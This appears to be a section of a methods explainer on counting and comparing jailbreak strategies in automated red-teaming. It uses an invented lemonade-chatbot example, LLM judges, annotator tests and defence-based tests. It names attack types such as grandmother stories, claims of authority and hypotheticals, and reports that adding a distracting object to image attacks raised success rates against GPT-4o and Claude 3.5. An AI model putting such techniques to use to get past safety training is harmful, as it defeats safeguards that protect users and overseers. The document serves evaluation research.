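People may also disagree because a pair of attacks has no single right answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem for LLM judges in general. They recommend that raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, because a forced choice does not distinguish a rater who finds both answers acceptable from one who firmly rejects the alternative.

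The difference can change which judge looks better. Suppose people label 200 pairs of lemonade attacks. In 160 pairs, only one answer is reasonable. The other 40 compare a story with a story about an inspector, and everyone considers both "same" and "different" reasonable but chooses "different" when forced to pick one. One judge gets all 160 clear pairs right and answers "same" for the other 40. Another answers "different" for those 40, as people do, but gets 24 of the clear pairs wrong.

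| Judge | Matches people's forced choices | Gives a reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right on every clear pair, "same" for hybrids | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong on 24 clear pairs, "different" for hybrids | 88% | 88% |

Requiring annotators to choose one answer favours the judge that makes real mistakes. Letting them mark every reasonable answer corrects this, but doesn't determine how many strategies there are. Both "same" and "different" may be reasonable answers for a hybrid pair, yet the choice can determine whether two groups are merged or counted separately. An honest report would give the count under each treatment of the hybrids, for example "between five and eight strategies", rather than choose one treatment without saying so.

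### Can a judge replace an annotator?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal procedure for deciding whether a model can take over from human annotators. At least three people label the same items. The procedure leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or the missing person comes closer to the remaining people's labels. A tie counts for both. Let $\rho_f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the missing person, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if a statistical test supports

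$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. If the model beats at least half the people, researchers may use it in their place.

This comparison is more demanding than a kappa with one annotator because it accounts for disagreement among people. It also requires more labels than either study above collected, since both had at most two people per item.

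But a lopsided sample can distort this procedure's result as easily as it distorts percentage agreement. Suppose three people agree about all 1,000 lemonade pairs, and 50 of the pairs share a strategy. A judge that always answers "different" ties with the left-out person on 950 pairs and loses on 50, so $\rho_f$ is 0.95 and $\rho_h$ is 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and plain matching as the measure of closeness, the judge passes against all three people. If half the pairs in the sample shared a strategy, $\rho_f$ would be 0.5 and the judge would fail.

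### Correcting for measured errors

If people have measured a judge's error rates, a researcher can use them to correct its results. Let $m$ be the rate of false merges, $s$ the rate of false splits and $q$ the share of all pairs that the judge calls "same". The true share $\pi$ satisfies

$$q = (1-s)\,\pi + m\,(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q-m}{1-s-m}.$$

The judge that found 25 of the 50 matching pairs and wrongly merged 25 of the other 950 has a false-split rate of 50% and a false-merge rate of about 2.6%. It calls 5% of pairs "same", which equals the true share given by the formula because the 25 missed matches and 25 wrong merges happen to cancel.

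In a large collection, 20 equally common strategies would produce a 5% share of matching pairs. Most of the uncertainty in this number of strategies comes from false merges, because so many pairs differ that even a small change in the false-merge rate has a large effect. With 950 non-matching pairs labelled by people, the estimated rate still has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Raising the false-merge rate from 2.6% to 3.6% increases the number of strategies to 33, and lowering it to 1.6% reduces the number to 14.

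The same idea works for labels if people have measured how often the judge mislabels each strategy as each of the others. Suppose it labels 20% of stories as hypotheticals and 10% of hypotheticals as stories, and the owner sees 80% stories and 20% hypotheticals. If $x$ is the true share of stories, then $0.8 = 0.8x + 0.1(1-x)$, so $x = 1$. Every attack was a story, and the effective number of strategies falls from 1.65 to 1. Seven strategies require 42 such error rates, but 397 require 157,212, which is probably more than any team of annotators could measure.

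Neither correction identifies which 20% of the labels are wrong, so the owner can correct the share but not the groups themselves. The error rates also apply only to the collection they were measured on. If a newer attacker writes more ciphers or hybrids, the owner has to measure the rates again, and comparing two attackers requires separate error rates for each.

### Testing strategies with a defence

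Another kind of test makes the victim model resist one attack's strategy and measures whether a second attack's strategy still works, so nobody has to judge whether the two look alike. It applies the criterion that two attacks share a strategy if the same fix stops both. *Auto-RT* (2025), an automated red-teaming system, includes a defence-based measure of diversity, and *JPRO* uses defences aimed at particular tactics.

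The café's owner could train the lemonade chatbot to refuse a few hundred grandmother stories and then try new attacks of several kinds. The results might look like this (invented figures):

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New grandmother stories succeed | 60% | 6% |
| Film scenes succeed | 50% | 8% |
| Claims of authority succeed | 50% | 45% |
| Hypotheticals succeed | 40% | 20% |
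| Ordinary questions get an answer | 98% | 97% |

The film scenes behave like the stories, but the claims of authority do not. The hypotheticals are in between, so the owner still has to decide how large a drop makes two strategies the same. The other two rows are controls. New grandmother stories must fail, or the defence has not worked against the attack it targets. The chatbot must still answer ordinary questions, or it may be refusing everything. The attacks should also seek secrets absent from training, such as the code to the back door, because otherwise the chatbot could have learned to protect the recipe instead of recognizing the stories.

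Tava's follow-up study shows why the first control is necessary. In one arm, the victim trained on a sample of the attacker's recent successes after every second attacker update. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success still succeeded about 14 percentage points more often than other attacks just after the victim's training, and about 13 points more often when the victim had not changed. Late in the run, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words, and around 60% of attacks still succeeded.

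Training on some of these nearly identical attacks did not stop the others. A weak defence is a much more likely explanation than a difference in strategy, although the defence test, applied mechanically, would count the strategies as different. Each round of training took only about 12 steps. Each training pair had a preferred and a rejected response, and the preferred one was a refusal for attacks and an answer for harmless requests. By the later rounds, the victim had shifted towards the preferred response on all of the last 20 pairs in each round, but it had not learned to refuse the strategy.

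A defence can also lower the success rate of unrelated attacks. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed set of attacks and tested it on four benchmarks of adversarial prompts. The attack success rate fell on all four, by 31% to 44% of its original value. The training set may have shared strategies with every benchmark, but the model may also have become more cautious in general. In a defence test, such caution would make two different strategies look related. It helps to include an attack clearly unrelated to the defence and measure how far its success rate falls.

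The test also works in reverse, when the victim model already resists an attack. FigStep, a published method that hides a request in an image, succeeded in only 3.4% of attacks on GPT-4o. *TreeTeaming* reports that adding a conspicuous harmless object as a distraction raised the rate to 87.5%. Against Claude 3.5, the rate rose from 0% to about 51%. The defenses that stopped the original attacks often failed against the modified ones, which is good evidence that the distraction is a separate technique. A judge that read both versions might well have dismissed the object as decoration.

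Still, the result of a defence test applies only to the victim model and defence tested. A keyword filter and a round of training could divide the same attacks differently. The result can also depend on which strategy the defence is built against. Training against all imagined settings might stop an attack that role-plays a customer, while training against that attack might not stop other hypotheticals. Because the test can give different results in each direction, the owner again needs a rule to turn them into groups.

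Testing ten strategies against one another requires ten separately defended victims and 100 success rates, each measured on enough attacks to be reliable. With 100 attacks, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, twice the drop for claims of authority in the table. Nobody has to label strategies, but someone still has to judge which attacks succeeded, and errors in those judgments can affect the results.

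Finally, before starting a defence test, the owner needs a set of attacks that supposedly share a strategy, and that grouping has to come from a person, a taxonomy or a strategy judge. The test is therefore better suited to checking a disputed boundary, such as the one between role play and hypotheticals, than to counting the strategies in a new collection.
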